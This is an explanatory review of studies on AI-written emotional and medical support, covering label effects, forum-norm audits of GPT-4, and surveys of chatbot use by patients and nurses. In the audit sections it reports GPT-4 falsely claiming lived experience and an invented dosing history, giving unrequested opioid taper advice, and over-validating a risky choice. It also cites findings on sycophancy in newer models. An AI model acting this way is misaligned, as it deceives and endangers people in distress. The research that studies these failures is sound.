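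Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, ran two experiments with 2,280 people in total. Participants read four exchanges in which a patient asked about giving up smoking, a colonoscopy, agoraphobia or acid reflux. Everyone saw the same answers, but the researchers labelled them as coming from a doctor, an AI, or a doctor working with AI. In the first experiment, participants rated the answers as more empathetic (*d* = 0.27) and more reliable (*d* = 0.28) with the doctor label than with the AI label, but no easier to understand.

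A *d* of 0.27 is a small effect. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen reader who saw the doctor label would give a higher empathy rating than a randomly chosen reader from the other group about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the label had no effect.

The mixed "human + AI" label did no better than the AI label, even though it was the only accurate one. ChatGPT had drafted all the answers and a doctor had edited them. Participants in the second experiment also said they would be less willing to follow advice that involved AI (*d* of at least 0.31). But when the researchers offered a link to the fictitious service behind the answers, 19.3% saved it under the doctor label, 18.5% under the AI label and 22.9% under the mixed label, and these differences are small enough to be chance. Saving a link takes little effort and doesn't commit anyone to following medical advice,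 but it was the only behaviour the study measured.

Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, asked people to describe an emotional situation of their own. Across nine studies with 6,282 participants, an AI wrote the responses, and the researchers told participants that either a person or an AI had written them. Participants found the responses attributed to a person more empathic and supportive than those attributed to an AI, mainly when the text emphasised shared feeling and care.

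The first of these studies found a label effect of *d* = 0.34. Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, a student project with 272 participants and a newer model, found 0.47, so better AI writing has not obviously removed the effect. Even so, participants in the replication who were told the text was written by AI still found it very empathic, rating it about 8.5 out of 10 on average, compared with 9.2 under the human label.

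Rubin and colleagues also found some evidence of authorship spillover. Participants who suspected that AI had helped with a supposedly human response rated it less empathic, though nobody had suggested this to them. But a response that feels hollow could itself make people suspect AI, so the suspicion may not have caused the low rating. Zhao found a pattern in the same direction, but it was too weak to distinguish from chance.

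### Comparing the label with the text

All the texts in those experiments came at least partly from AI. Other researchers have also included human replies to see whether authorship or wording matters more.

Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, used 65 questions from a Reddit forum where doctors answer the public, each with one reply from a doctor and one from ChatGPT. Each of 1,454 participants read a single reply with a true or false label saying who wrote it. On a scale from 1 to 5, the doctor label raised empathy ratings by 0.25 points for doctors' replies and 0.35 for ChatGPT's. ChatGPT's replies were rated about a full point higher than doctors' under either label. Trained coders who didn't know who had written each reply found more reassurance and validation in ChatGPT's and thought the doctors' seemed far more rushed.

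Ruben and colleagues call the label effect large, which seems to contradict the other studies. This is probably because their statistical tests appear to use the average rating for each question instead of each person's rating. Averaging removes much of the disagreement between people, so the same 0.3 points is larger relative to the remaining variation. On the rating scale, the label effect was modest, about a third the size of the effect of the text.

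*Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) compared replies from GPT-4 with replies from trained volunteers at a Toronto crisis line. GPT-4's replies scored 0.83 points higher on a five-point compassion scale when raters didn't know who had written them, but only 0.38 points higher when they did. The gap may have narrowed because raters saw both replies together and could compare the authors directly. However, the volunteers were trained for telephone calls, which rely heavily on tone of voice and listening, and here they had to write one short paragraph.

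Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, concluded from two experiments on relationship advice that there was little evidence of a penalty for AI. The results of their first experiment, with 641 participants, are closer to earlier findings than this conclusion suggests. AI-written advice received an average quality rating of 4.13 out of 5 when labelled as human and 3.91 when labelled as AI, a difference of roughly 0.23 standard deviations. The overall effect of the label on quality had a *p* value of 0.038, which many researchers would call significant, but Festor and colleagues had set a stricter threshold of 0.01. These results seem to fit a small effect better than no effect.

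### Rating AI higher but choosing a human

People who rate AI replies highly may still not want them. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) reports four studies in which participants chose between a human and an AI, then received a real response from that source. In the first three studies, participants imagined themselves in situations such as arriving to visit their father and finding that he had just died. In the fourth, 148 people described six experiences of their own and later received responses to up to two of them.

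Participants chose the human over the AI 57% to 62% of the time, yet they rated the AI responses as more empathic and said these made them feel more heard. In the first two studies, the AI led by more than 0.8 points on a seven-point scale. The lead shrank to about 0.2 in the third study, where crisis volunteers and others selected for their empathy wrote the human responses. It was 0.26 in the fourth, where strangers recruited online wrote them. The size of the AI's lead depends a great deal on who writes the human responses.

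Wenger and colleagues call this combination a paradox, but it may have an ordinary explanation. People rated only the responses they had chosen to receive, and they might turn to a person about a bereavement but to an AI about a bad day at work, which is probably easier to answer well. They may also value knowing that somebody took the time to reply, even if the reply is clumsier. Oddly, though, participants thought the AI had put in more effort. Either they forgot that writing takes an AI no effort, or they were judging how much effort the text would have taken a human.

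In the fourth study, 48% of participants chose the human more often than the AI, 26% chose the AI more often, and 26% split their choices evenly.

### Groups of AI supporters

A forum post can draw several replies, while a chatbot user normally hears from one source. Some developers have started to imitate forums. The app Duxiang, for example, lets people post their thoughts and get replies from several AI characters that act as friends.

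Hu, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in three experiments in *From Dyads to Groups*. Participants recalled an event that had made them angry or afraid and discussed it with agents openly presented as AI and named "Agent 1", "Agent 2" and so on. They then rated how much the conversation had helped, from 1 to 7.

Only the first experiment, which analysed data from 140 people, compared a single agent with a group. Two agents scored 5.39 and one scored 4.83, a gap of about a third of a standard deviation. Participants also felt more connected to the pair, which statistically accounted for most of the difference. In the second experiment, scores did not differ significantly between groups of two, three and four agents. In the third, with 215 people, the researchers made some agents comforting and others informative. Mixed pairs scored highest, at 4.90 and 5.01, and two informative agents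 scored lowest, at 4.30. Hu and colleagues treat this as support for their hypothesis that the mix matters, but the *p*-value of 0.087 is above the usual threshold of 0.05.

The case for groups therefore depends on one comparison, and later results weaken it. Ordinary pairs of agents scored only 4.91 and 4.82 in the second and third experiments, about the same as the single agent in the first. The samples were different, so this comparison is rough, but it suggests that the pair's 5.39 in the first experiment may have been unusually high. Most participants also gave two ratings, one for anger and one for fear, and the analysis appears to treat these as coming from different people, which would make the result look more certain than it is. The pair also had extra instructions to behave like a realistic group chat, so the number of agents wasn't the only difference.

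If the effect is real, it raises a further problem for forums, because several undisclosed bots replying to one post could look like a crowd of sympathetic members. This would be much more misleading than a single disguised account.

### The dilemma over disclosure

Services that use AI for support seem to do wrong whether or not they disclose it, because telling people that AI wrote a message makes it less comforting, and not telling them deceives people who are in distress.

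The experiments support the first half of this dilemma, but the loss is usually small. Comparing AI text labelled as AI with human text labelled as human is more useful for a service that wants to be honest.

| Study | Measure | AI text, labelled AI | Human text, labelled human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruben and colleagues | Empathy, out of 5 | 3.30 | 2.58 |
| Ovsyannikova and colleagues, fourth experiment | Compassion, out of 5 | 3.91 | 3.41 |
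| Festor and colleagues, first experiment | Overall quality, out of 5 | 3.91 | 3.64 |

In all three, the AI text still did better than the human text when it was labeled as AI. Ovsyannikova and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people felt equally heard by an AI and a human when both were labeled truthfully. These results provide little evidence that disclosure makes AI support worthless.

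These findings may not apply to a health forum, for two reasons. First, none of the human writers was chosen for having been through the same illness or loss as the reader, and that shared experience is the main thing a peer supporter has to offer. Second, a small average effect can hide a large effect in a few people. Most participants were online volunteers on an ordinary day, so the samples were unlikely to include someone like the person PeerPen's moderator worried about.

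It is also debatable whether the label effect is a mistake that services should try to correct. Reis and colleagues call it a bias and want to find ways to counteract it. That is reasonable for judgments of reliability, because identical advice about acid reflux is equally sound whoever wrote it. But part of the value of sympathy is that another person read the post and cared enough to answer, and readers learn from the label whether that happened. Someone who finds "I'm so sorry" less comforting from a machine is therefore not necessarily making a mistake.

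The second half of the dilemma, that concealing the use of AI deceives people, is plainly true of a bot that poses as a patient but less clearly true of a person who uses a writing aid. A supporter who reads a post, decides what to say and accepts one better phrase from HAILEY has still done what the reader assumes they did, but one who just clicks "generate" and then "send" has not. Saying nothing about the AI can mislead readers because they seem to assume that unlabelled text was written by a person. In the experiment by Festor and colleagues, AI-written advice scored 4.08 for quality with no label, close to the 4.13 it scored with a human label.

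Kim and colleagues suggest distinguishing replies that AI generated, revised or only lightly touched up, and letting people who ask for help refuse AI-assisted replies. Graded labels would be more accurate than a single "AI" label. But Reis and colleagues found that readers marked down "human + AI" advice as much as pure AI advice, so supporters who admit to taking one phrase from AI might be marked down as if AI had written the whole reply, which gives them a reason not to disclose it. Different wording might help, since Reis and colleagues mention another study in which people trusted a human and AI working together more when assured that the human had the final decision.

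Hiding the use of AI may not keep its advantage for long either. Labelling a message as human helps only while readers believe the label, and as AI writing becomes more common, they will increasingly suspect that messages from real people were written by AI too. A forum that hides its use of AI would then weaken the trust that its human members depend on.

Asking people beforehand whether they want support from AI or from a person avoids much of the dilemma. The choices in Wenger and colleagues' fourth study suggest that a fair number would accept AI support and more would prefer a person, so a simple setting could serve both groups. The setting would not help someone who wants a human reply when no human is available.

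### Ratings and lasting benefit

Almost all these results are ratings that people gave within minutes of reading a message or finishing a chat. They can't show whether a person slept better that night, saw a doctor, or still felt supported a week later. Ratings are also an uncertain guide to what people will do. In Reis and colleagues' study, participants who gave higher ratings were more likely to save the link, but participants in Wenger's study chose the human more often even though they rated the AI's responses higher.

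An experiment that shows each person one reply also measures only their first reaction, not the effect of repetition. Morris told Gizmodo that the GPT-3 messages were well written but formulaic, and that after a while one could recognise them. One of PeerPen's participants expected the same to happen if everyone on Reddit used the tool. "It must be a real struggle" may comfort someone the first time but irritate them by the tenth. Current models write with more variety than GPT-3, but they too would need testing over weeks of use.

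A reply can be rated highly for empathy and still not give people the help they need. Some of HAILEY's users pointed out that people sometimes need practical steps more than sympathy. For example, a warm reply to someone who has stopped taking their heart medication could score very well even if it left out the advice to call a doctor.

AI writing help might affect supporters for longer than it affects any one reader, and the effect could be good or bad. Seventy percent of the supporters who used HAILEY said they felt more confident giving support afterwards. Sharma and colleagues did not later test them without it, so it is unclear whether they had learned to write better replies or had only become used to having help.

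## Checks of AI replies against the norms of health forums

In an audit of AI text, researchers have a model reply to real posts and judge the replies without posting them. This avoids sending untested messages to people in distress, and it lets researchers look for faults that a reader might miss, such as a dangerous dose in a warm, well-written reply.

Whether a reply is faulty depends partly on the setting. Advice on cutting down a medicine is normal from a doctor, but some recovery forums forbid members to give it. Forums have many such norms, some written as rules and others that members pick up by reading. Members already paste AI-written text into these forums, and it also arrives through tools such as Reddit Answers, which a later section covers. *Follow the Rules (or Not)* (Mittal, Kasson and colleagues, 2026) tested how well GPT-4's replies followed the norms of forums for people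 recovering from opioid use.

### Finding out what a forum expects

Mittal and colleagues used 17,341 posts written on five Reddit forums between 2018 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Many people in these forums take methadone or Suboxone, medicines that reduce withdrawal and craving. They ask how to start, live with or come off these medicines.

The researchers drew up their inventory of norms from three sources:

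- **Written rules.** The five forums had 42 rules between them. After the researchers removed those that didn't concern written replies, such as age limits, the rest fell into six groups. One group forbids prescriptive guidance, meaning unrequested advice on doses or treatment plans.
- **Votes.** For ten posts from each forum, reviewers compared the comment that members had voted highest with the one they had voted lowest, and worked out what might explain the difference.
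- **Earlier research.** A search of the literature produced 61 relevant articles on how people give support in online health communities.

In one example, someone posted that they regretted choosing methadone over quitting outright. The highest-voted comment came from a person who had been homeless and now had a flat, four cats and a dog, while the lowest-voted began, "Yes, biggest mistake of my life." The reviewers inferred that members value hope and first-hand experience. Votes are a sensible way to find unwritten norms, but they measure what other members liked, which may differ from what helped the person who posted.

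The researchers tested 21 of the 25 norms in the final inventory. Most of the others, such as remembering earlier conversations, can't be judged from a single reply. The researchers also left out a rule in the Suboxone forum that encourages members to disclose their use of AI, because testing it would require observing what people post.

### How often GPT-4's replies followed the norms

The researchers gave a June 2023 version of GPT-4 each post with the forum's name and description, and told it to write a reply that someone could offer there. They then gave a different LLM, Llama 3, a definition of each norm, usually with examples, and had it judge whether the reply followed that norm.

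To check the judge, people labelled 50 replies for each norm. The last column of the table gives the judge's F1 score against these labels. The score runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the judge wrongly counts a reply or misses one it should count.

| Norm | Replies that followed it | Judge's F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Respect anonymity | 94% | 0.94 |
| Avoid information overload | 85% | 0.76 |
| Validate the person's feelings | 75% | 0.76 |
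| Avoid prescriptive guidance | 65% | 0.74 |
| Offer hope and reassurance | 60% | 0.95 |
| Match the support to the person's need | 60% | 0.95 |
| Share lived experience | 30% | 0.71 |
| Cite sources | 5% | 0.70 |

The most worrying result is that 40% of replies did not fit the member's need, and the judge was good at identifying these replies. When one member asked about recovery without medication, GPT-4 listed medications. Some cases are more debatable. Another member wrote "I'm just tired all the time" and asked how long it would last. GPT-4 explained that withdrawal symptoms can persist for several months. The reviewers thought this reply missed the distress in the post, but it did answer the question.

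The 35% figure for replies with prescriptive guidance is less certain. The judge sometimes counted a reply as prescriptive when it only repeated a dose the member had mentioned, so the true share may be lower. Fifty examples are also too few to measure the judge's accuracy well. If its labels matched people's labels on 75% of them, its true accuracy could plausibly be between about 62% and 85%.

Still, some replies clearly broke the rule. GPT-4's reply to a person who was thinking of coming off Suboxone included a schedule for lowering the dose and a claim that most people could finish in two weeks. The reply was based on guesses about what the person was taking and how their treatment had gone.

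Mittal and colleagues did not run their judges on forum members' own comments. Members break these norms too, and one of the low-voted comments told a stranger how much Suboxone to take each day. Without that comparison, the audit can't show whether GPT-4 gives such advice more or less often than the people it would be replying alongside. It also can't show whether GPT-4 cites sources more or less often than members, few of whom do so in their comments.

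### When following a norm does harm

Three reviewers with clinical expertise in substance use also read the 50 replies for each norm and listed the problems they saw. Some of the worst problems were in replies that followed a norm.

Sharing lived experience is the clearest example. GPT-4 wrote, "I have been through the process of quitting subs myself", which was false, like CASS's "same here". Another reply used an invented history of starting on 2 mg to support medical advice, calling that dose a bit high and telling the reader to try less. A reader could easily trust this more than a plain recommendation because it seems to come from experience.

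An AI has no lived experience, so it should score zero on this norm. The reported 30% is probably too high, since the judge sometimes counted phrases like "I completely understand your frustration" as lived experience. The instructions may have encouraged GPT-4 to claim such experience, because they asked for a reply suited to the forum and did not tell it to write as an AI.

Some models invent a past when asked to sound like a peer, but others don't. *When AI Says "I have been in similar situations"* (Goel, Goyal et al., 2026) tested how three small or older models reply as peers to people caring for a relative with dementia. Llama 3.1 claimed to have "been in similar situations", while GPT-4o-mini wrote that "many caregivers share these feelings", which is supportive without making a false claim.

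A general statement about what many carers feel is honest, but it lacks the practical knowledge that carers gain from experience. In the same study, the most common kind of personal story from human carers was about dealing with doctors, care homes and insurers. One carer had learned to ask a care home about its staffing and how it handled changes in behaviour.

Validation can also be the wrong response. When a member wanted to stop taking their medicine for opioid addiction, GPT-4 replied that these feelings were "completely valid" and did not mention the risks, which can include relapse and overdose. The reviewers would have preferred a gentle question about why the person wanted to stop, which can be just as kind and might reveal a problem that a doctor could fix.

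Norms can also conflict. In 80% of replies, GPT-4 used the forums' own vocabulary, including "clean" and "addicts". Members sometimes use these words about themselves as a joke, but the US National Institute on Drug Abuse advises against them because they are stigmatising. In other replies, GPT-4 avoided telling the person what to do when they seemed to need urgent medical help, or told someone to trust their instincts about stopping treatment while adding that most experts recommend continuing.

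For these reasons, adding up the conformity rates would not produce a meaningful safety score, and a moderator who checks only for broken rules would let many of these replies through. The harms are the reviewers' predictions. Nobody received the replies, so the audit can't show whether anyone would have changed a dose, ignored the advice or left the forum.

### Peer supporters and professionals judge support differently

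Mittal and colleagues took their norms largely from peers but relied on clinical experts to identify harm. The two groups can disagree about what good support is. In *Is This Really a Human Peer Supporter?*, Sim, Lee and Choo (2025) studied this disagreement in Singapore, in conversations where an LLM helped the supporter.

Twelve trained peer supporters each chatted for about half an hour with a version of GPT-4o that played a client distressed about things like school and friendships. After each of the client's messages, GPT-4o suggested three replies to the supporter: an open question, an expression of empathy, and reassurance or guidance. Nine of the twelve used at least one suggestion, usually after rewording it. Six mental health professionals, mostly counsellors, then each watched and commented on two recordings.

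The supporters said they tried to avoid giving advice, but the professionals thought several of them gave it before they understood the problem. The professionals also thought supporters missed signs of distress. For example, when the client mentioned wanting to "escape from all these", the supporter moved towards solutions without asking more. One supporter wrote "I am just like you too" and described talking to people about their own worries. A professional felt this didn't suit the client's low mood and missed a chance to explore it.

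An audit's result on sharing experience would depend on whose standard it used. Sharing experience is a norm in Mittal and colleagues' inventory, supported by both votes and earlier research, so the same sentence could meet a forum's standard and fail a counsellor's. Sim and colleagues point out that practical advice and brief check-ins can be a normal way to show care, especially where people tend not to discuss feelings openly, and they don't assume the professionals are right. But this is a better defence of giving advice early than of missing a possible reference to suicide.

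The study also reports weak agreement between the two groups' numerical ratings, with correlations of about 0.2. These ratings measured how human and realistic the simulated client seemed, not the quality of the support, so the evidence that the groups disagreed about support comes from the professionals' comments. Only one professional reviewed each session, so it is hard to tell a difference between professions from a difference between two people. Because the client was a program, no distressed person could report which replies had helped.

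Professionals disagree with each other as well. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three psychiatrists scored AI replies about mental health using the same criteria. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, and their differences were systematic, which suggests different principles and not just carelessness. An audit that reports a single expert score can hide such disagreement on the topics where it matters most.

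In *Large Language Models in Peer-Run Community Behavioral Health Services* (2026), peer support workers also complained that models tend to write "patient" and "compliance" where the workers would say "service user" and "choice". In the opioid forums, by contrast, GPT-4 picked up members' slang too readily. Developers can adjust a model's vocabulary in either direction, but they first have to decide whose language it should use.

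### Whether newer models have the same faults

No published audit appears to have tested the leading models of 2026 on forum posts against a full inventory of norms. Other tests cover some of the same faults, with mixed results.

Unrequested dosing advice seems to have become less common. *Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026) tested 41 models, from GPT-3.5 to Claude Fable 5, on 19 written mental health cases. Each case had three versions, in which a clinician, a relative or the patient asked for advice. Of the replies to patients and relatives, 95% recommended seeing a professional. When models mentioned lisdexamfetamine, a drug for binge eating, they gave a dose in 70 of 240 replies to clinicians but only 4 of 265 replies to patients and relatives.

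That is encouraging, but none of the cases involved coming off opioids, and the models were answering someone who had asked them directly. A model may be less careful when a forum member asks it to write a comment.

The replies still seem poorly sourced. In Flathers and colleagues' audit, about 20% of replies mentioned the US drug regulator, usually to say that it had approved something. Fewer than 1% of replies to patients and relatives mentioned the British guideline body NICE, and fewer than 1% used the abbreviation APA, as in the American Psychiatric Association. In replies to questions about therapy, 47% called an option "evidence-based", a term that gives readers no source to check.

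The quality of advice on drug use itself can vary greatly between models. Choo, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Harm Reduction Advice From Large Language Models*, scored four models on their advice about filtering tablets before injecting them, which some people do to reduce the damage, and about finding local services. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 87% and ChatGPT-4o 77%, while a version of DeepSeek R1 scored 22% and Llama 4 18%. Results for GPT-4 are therefore a poor guide to how another model would reply on the same forum.

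A newer model can be safer in some respects and less safe in others. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) scored GPT-4o and the later GPT-5-mini out of 10 on mental health conversations. Crisis detection rose from 8.03 to 8.95, but the safety of the advice fell from 9.79 to 9.28. Empathy hardly changed. GPT-5-mini is a small model, which may explain part of the drop in advice safety.

Over-validation persists in recent models. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight of them, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter people when they need an honest answer. It also tested for the opposite fault, coldness, which is failing to acknowledge feelings that deserve it. With ordinary instructions, the models were often sycophantic and rarely cold. They made 94% of the sycophantic failures after the first reply. Mittal and colleagues looked at only one reply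 per post, so their method would miss most such failures in a longer exchange.

Instructing the eight models to put accuracy first made all of them less sycophantic, but most also failed more often to acknowledge people's feelings. About half of these new failures were severe. A forum that gives its chatbot this instruction might get fewer replies that call a risky decision "completely valid", but more that correct a frightened person without first acknowledging their fear.

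## Surveys of patients' and nurses' willingness to use chatbots

*From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports that 34% of American adults use chatbots for at least one of eight health-related reasons. The figures come from a June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults on a standing panel meant to represent the whole adult population. The most common reasons were getting information quickly (28%) and working out what was causing symptoms (25%). Another 20% used chatbots to understand lab results, and 18% to ask about things they were uncomfortable discussing. The least common use, deciding whether to see a doctor (15%), may be the riskiest, because a wrong answer could keep a sick person at home.

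Other polls give similar figures. The health policy research organisation KFF (2026) found that 29% of adults used AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% two years earlier. West Health (2026) put the figure at one in four in a survey of more than 5,500 adults in late 2025. Fewer people ask AI for mental health information or advice; 16% had done so in the past year in a poll of 1,343 adults described in SSRS's *KFF Tracking Poll on Health Information and Trust*.

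Younger, richer and better-educated people are more likely to use chatbots for health. In Kikuchi and colleagues' survey, 44% of adults under 30 did so, compared with 17% of those aged 65 or over, and 48% of upper-income adults did so, compared with 28% of lower-income adults. The gap was larger still between people who were mainly excited about AI (60%) and those who were mainly concerned (21%). The people who tend to need the most care are therefore less likely to use chatbots. However, about one in five people who used AI for health told KFF that trouble affording or getting care was a major reason, and the share was larger among young and lower-income users.

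In a Pew Research Center (2026) survey, 34% of adults said they used chatbots for health. Of these users, 47% called the information extremely or very helpful, 48% somewhat helpful and 5% unhelpful. About 16% of all adults therefore both used chatbots for health and found the information extremely or very helpful. According to the published questionnaire, Pew put the health questions only to the 51% of adults who currently use chatbots, so the survey would have missed anyone who had tried one, found it useless and stopped.

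### How recruiting regular users inflates helpfulness

This problem is worse in research on emotional support. *Seeking Emotional and Mental Health Support From Generative AI* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied 270 people who regularly used ChatGPT for this purpose. The researchers screened 4,387 people in April 2024 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. To qualify, people had to have used ChatGPT at least three times in the past year and to use AI for emotional or mental health needs. The researchers then excluded anyone who had used ChatGPT for emotional support only once or twice.

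The 270 participants came from 29 countries, with 38% from South Africa, and had an average age of 30. Most used ChatGPT for support a couple of times a month or less. They asked it how to calm anxiety, how to get over a break-up and whether their feelings were normal. Several wanted to talk without burdening their friends. On a four-point scale, 37% rated ChatGPT very helpful, 36% helpful and 26% a little helpful. One person chose "not helpful at all".

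Some participants still described bad experiences. One woman "felt like a loser" for talking to an AI, and others found ChatGPT cold when it told them to seek medical help. The chatbot may have been correctly following its safety rules when it gave that advice, so a low rating doesn't always mean a bad answer. Luo and colleagues did not test which personal characteristics were associated with higher ratings.

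An invented example shows how much recruitment could matter. Suppose 1,000 people try ChatGPT for emotional support and 350 find it helpful. Of those 350, 60% keep using it, compared with only 12% of the other 650.

| | Found it helpful | Did not | Share who found it helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who tried it | 350 | 650 | 35% |
| People who kept using it | 210 | 78 | 73% |

A researcher who recruited only people still using ChatGPT would report that 73% found it helpful, but the figure among everyone who tried it would be 35%. The 73% is about the same as the share of Luo and colleagues' participants who chose one of the top two ratings.

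The general rule is easiest to write in odds, the number of people who found it helpful divided by the number who did not:

odds among continuing users = odds among everyone who tried it × *k*

Here *k* is the share of helped people who continue, divided by the share of other people who continue. In the example it is 60/12, or 5. A reported 73% would correspond to 57% among everyone who tried the chatbot if *k* were 2, and to 21% if *k* were 10.

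Nobody knows the value of *k* for ChatGPT. It is more likely to be above 1 than below, because people usually have more reason to return to a tool that helps them, and the survey would then overstate how many people the chatbot helped. But some people stop because they feel better, so *k* could be below 1, and the survey would then understate that number. To measure *k*, researchers would have to survey everyone who had ever tried the chatbot, including those who gave up after one conversation.

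### A chatbot for food, housing and other social needs

Sezgin, Jackson and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating user experiences with an AI chatbot for health-related social needs*, avoided part of this problem by giving people a chatbot they had not chosen. The chatbot, DAPHNE, helps families find services such as food banks and housing support. It uses LLMs to interpret requests and word its replies, but takes the services it recommends from a live directory, Findhelp.org.

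The researchers used Prolific to recruit adults who cared for a child and had a household income below $40,000. Between January and March 2025, participants worked through three set tasks, such as finding a nearby food programme and its opening hours, and then explored DAPHNE freely. Of the 128 people in the analysis, 98% had at least one unmet social need, and about three-quarters had recently been short of food or money.

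Participants gave DAPHNE average ratings of 84.7 out of 100 for usability, 4.1 out of 5 for trust and 8.0 out of 10 for willingness to recommend it. They found that it took little effort to use, and 94% called it helpful for identifying services. Participants still wanted direct links, clearer rules on who qualified for each service, and a voice option.

Few characteristics predicted these ratings. People whose transport problems had kept them from medical appointments had about three times the odds of giving a higher trust rating, but the link could be very weak or very strong (95% confidence interval 1.03 to 10.7). People with any transport difficulty also rated their willingness to recommend DAPHNE 0.89 points higher. Perhaps a quick local search is more useful to someone who can't easily travel. But Sezgin and colleagues tested many such links, so a few would probably look significant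 by chance.

Selection may have raised the scores here too. The analysis excluded 39 of the 167 people recruited because they did not complete every activity, and those who found DAPHNE tiresome may have been more likely to stop. Nearly all the participants (95%) had used chatbots or voice assistants before. The researchers did not formally check whether DAPHNE's recommendations were accurate, so the trust score shows only that people believed them. They also did not follow up to see whether anyone got food or housing, which matters more than how easy the search was.

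### How many nurses use chatbots at work

Nurses have taken up AI quickly, though estimates of how many use it vary widely. The *Annual State of Nursing Report* (2026) from Incredible Health, an American recruitment company, surveyed 2,240 nurses and found that 44% used AI at work, up from 15% a year earlier. *Workplace Policy Awareness, Training, and Supervisory Support* (Carter, 2026) surveyed 1,136 American nurses in June and July 2026 and found that 65.3% had used generative AI for a work task in the previous 12 months.

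Carter's figure is probably too high for American nurses as a whole. The participants came from a commercial online survey panel, so they may be more comfortable with technology than other nurses. Managers and advanced practice nurses were both more likely than bedside nurses to use AI, and together they made up 35% of the sample but only about 18% of the national nursing workforce.

Some answers also contradict each other. Of the 394 nurses who said they had not used generative AI for work in the past year, 129 reported using it for clinical tasks at least occasionally, including 40 who reported weekly or daily use. Carter attributes this to the second question, which did not specify a time period. That could explain the answers of nurses who had stopped using AI, but not of those who use it every week. Some participants probably misread a question or clicked through too quickly.

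Among AI users in Incredible Health's survey, the most common tasks were documentation and patient education materials (37% each), followed by looking up drugs or clinical information (32%). About 65% used a general-purpose assistant such as Copilot or ChatGPT, while 34% used a tool made for healthcare. *Exploring the application of generative artificial intelligence in nursing* describes a similar pattern in China, where nurses used generative AI widely but superficially, and mainly for health education.

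### Public chatbots without the employer's approval

In *Shadow AI in Swedish Health Care*, Petersson, Irgang and colleagues (2026) use the term "shadow AI" for medical professionals' use of unauthorised AI tools. A reliable figure for nurses alone is hard to find. Fierce Healthcare's *57% of healthcare professionals have encountered or used unauthorized AI tools* covers a December 2025 survey of 518 American healthcare professionals, including clinicians and administrators. Of those surveyed, 17% admitted using an unauthorised tool, and one in ten had used one for direct patient care. Wolters Kluwer (2026), the company behind the survey, reports that half of respondents gave faster work as a reason for unauthorised use. The company sells approved AI tools to hospitals, so it benefits if hospitals worry about unapproved ones.

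*Shadow AI goes ‘mainstream’ in healthcare*, from Becker's Hospital Review, reports a much higher figure than 17%. It describes a survey in which 58% of 136 front-line staff had used generic tools such as ChatGPT for work in the past month. Some employers allow these tools, so this figure may overstate how many staff break the rules. The 17% figure may be too low, because people may not want to admit breaking a rule, even in a survey.

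Carter asked nurses whether their workplace had a policy on AI in patient care, but not whether their employer had approved the tools. Of the nurses surveyed, 32.5% said there was no policy and 20.5% didn't know. The published odds ratios imply that about 330 of the 742 nurses who had used AI for work, or 45%, gave one of these two answers. These nurses were not necessarily breaking a rule, but they knew of no rule about what they could safely type into a chatbot.

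An ordinary task can put a patient's privacy at risk. Suppose a nurse pastes a discharge note into a public chatbot on her own phone and asks for a plain-English version. The patient's name, diagnosis and medicines are now on the servers of a company that may have no contract with the hospital. The hospital can't see the nurse's account, so it can't check how long the company keeps the note or whether the company trains models on the text. If the information leaks, the hospital may not know which patients to warn.

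In the United States, the health privacy law HIPAA generally requires a hospital to have a contract with an outside company that handles identifiable patient information on its behalf. A nurse's personal chatbot account doesn't come with such a contract. Deleting the patient's name helps but may not be enough, because an age, a rare diagnosis and an admission date can identify someone in a small town. Patients can weigh this risk when they type in their own details, but they have no say when a nurse pastes in a note about them. In Kikuchi and colleagues' survey, 26% of people who used chatbots for health were not comfortable sharing personal health information with one.

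European law requires software intended for diagnosis or treatment to pass a medical device assessment, which ChatGPT had not done when Petersson and colleagues surveyed 357 Swedish doctors in the winter of 2023–24. The doctors who described unauthorised use mostly relied on ChatGPT, through personal accounts and private devices. They used it for second opinions and paperwork, partly because official systems did not meet their needs. All 357 already used some form of AI, so the survey can't measure how common unauthorised use was.

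A ban would leave those needs unmet. Some hospitals have instead given staff a secure chatbot. *Utilization of a HIPAA-compliant large language model chatbot* describes a children's hospital that launched one in November 2023. This deals with the privacy problem, but nurses still have to check the answers.

### Opinions about chatbots that nurses have not used

In many acceptance surveys, nurses answer questions about tools they have never tried. In *Exploring Nurses' Perspectives on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Chatbots*, Lialiou, Katsiroumpa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 276 Greek nurses in October 2025 about chatbots for mental health support. They recruited the nurses through nursing groups on social media such as Facebook and LinkedIn, and included only those who spent at least 30 minutes a day online.

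The questionnaire combined a five-item scale on mental health chatbots with another five-item scale on AI in general. Each has two parts.

| What the nurses rated | Range | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Technical advantages of mental health chatbots | 1–5 | 1.76 |
| Personal advantages of mental health chatbots | 1–5 | 3.26 |
| Acceptance of AI | 0–10 | 5.15 |
| Fear of AI | 0–10 | 5.72 |

Lialiou and colleagues conclude that nurses' attitudes were moderately positive, which is a generous reading of their results. The score for technical advantages was far below the scale's midpoint of 3, and fear of AI was slightly higher than acceptance. They also write that nurses who saw more personal benefits tended to be more fearful, but the correlation was 0.001, so there was practically no relationship.

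Men scored higher than women on personal advantages (by 0.55 points), acceptance (1.59) and fear (0.77), though only 51 men took part. Nurses who rated their digital skills higher were slightly more accepting of AI, and those who were worse off financially were more afraid of it. Older nurses and those who spent more time online saw more technical advantages, but ten extra years of age added only about 0.1 points. Together, the five characteristics in the analysis explained between 3.7% and 10.1% of the variation in each score, too little for a manager to predict which nurses would welcome a chatbot.

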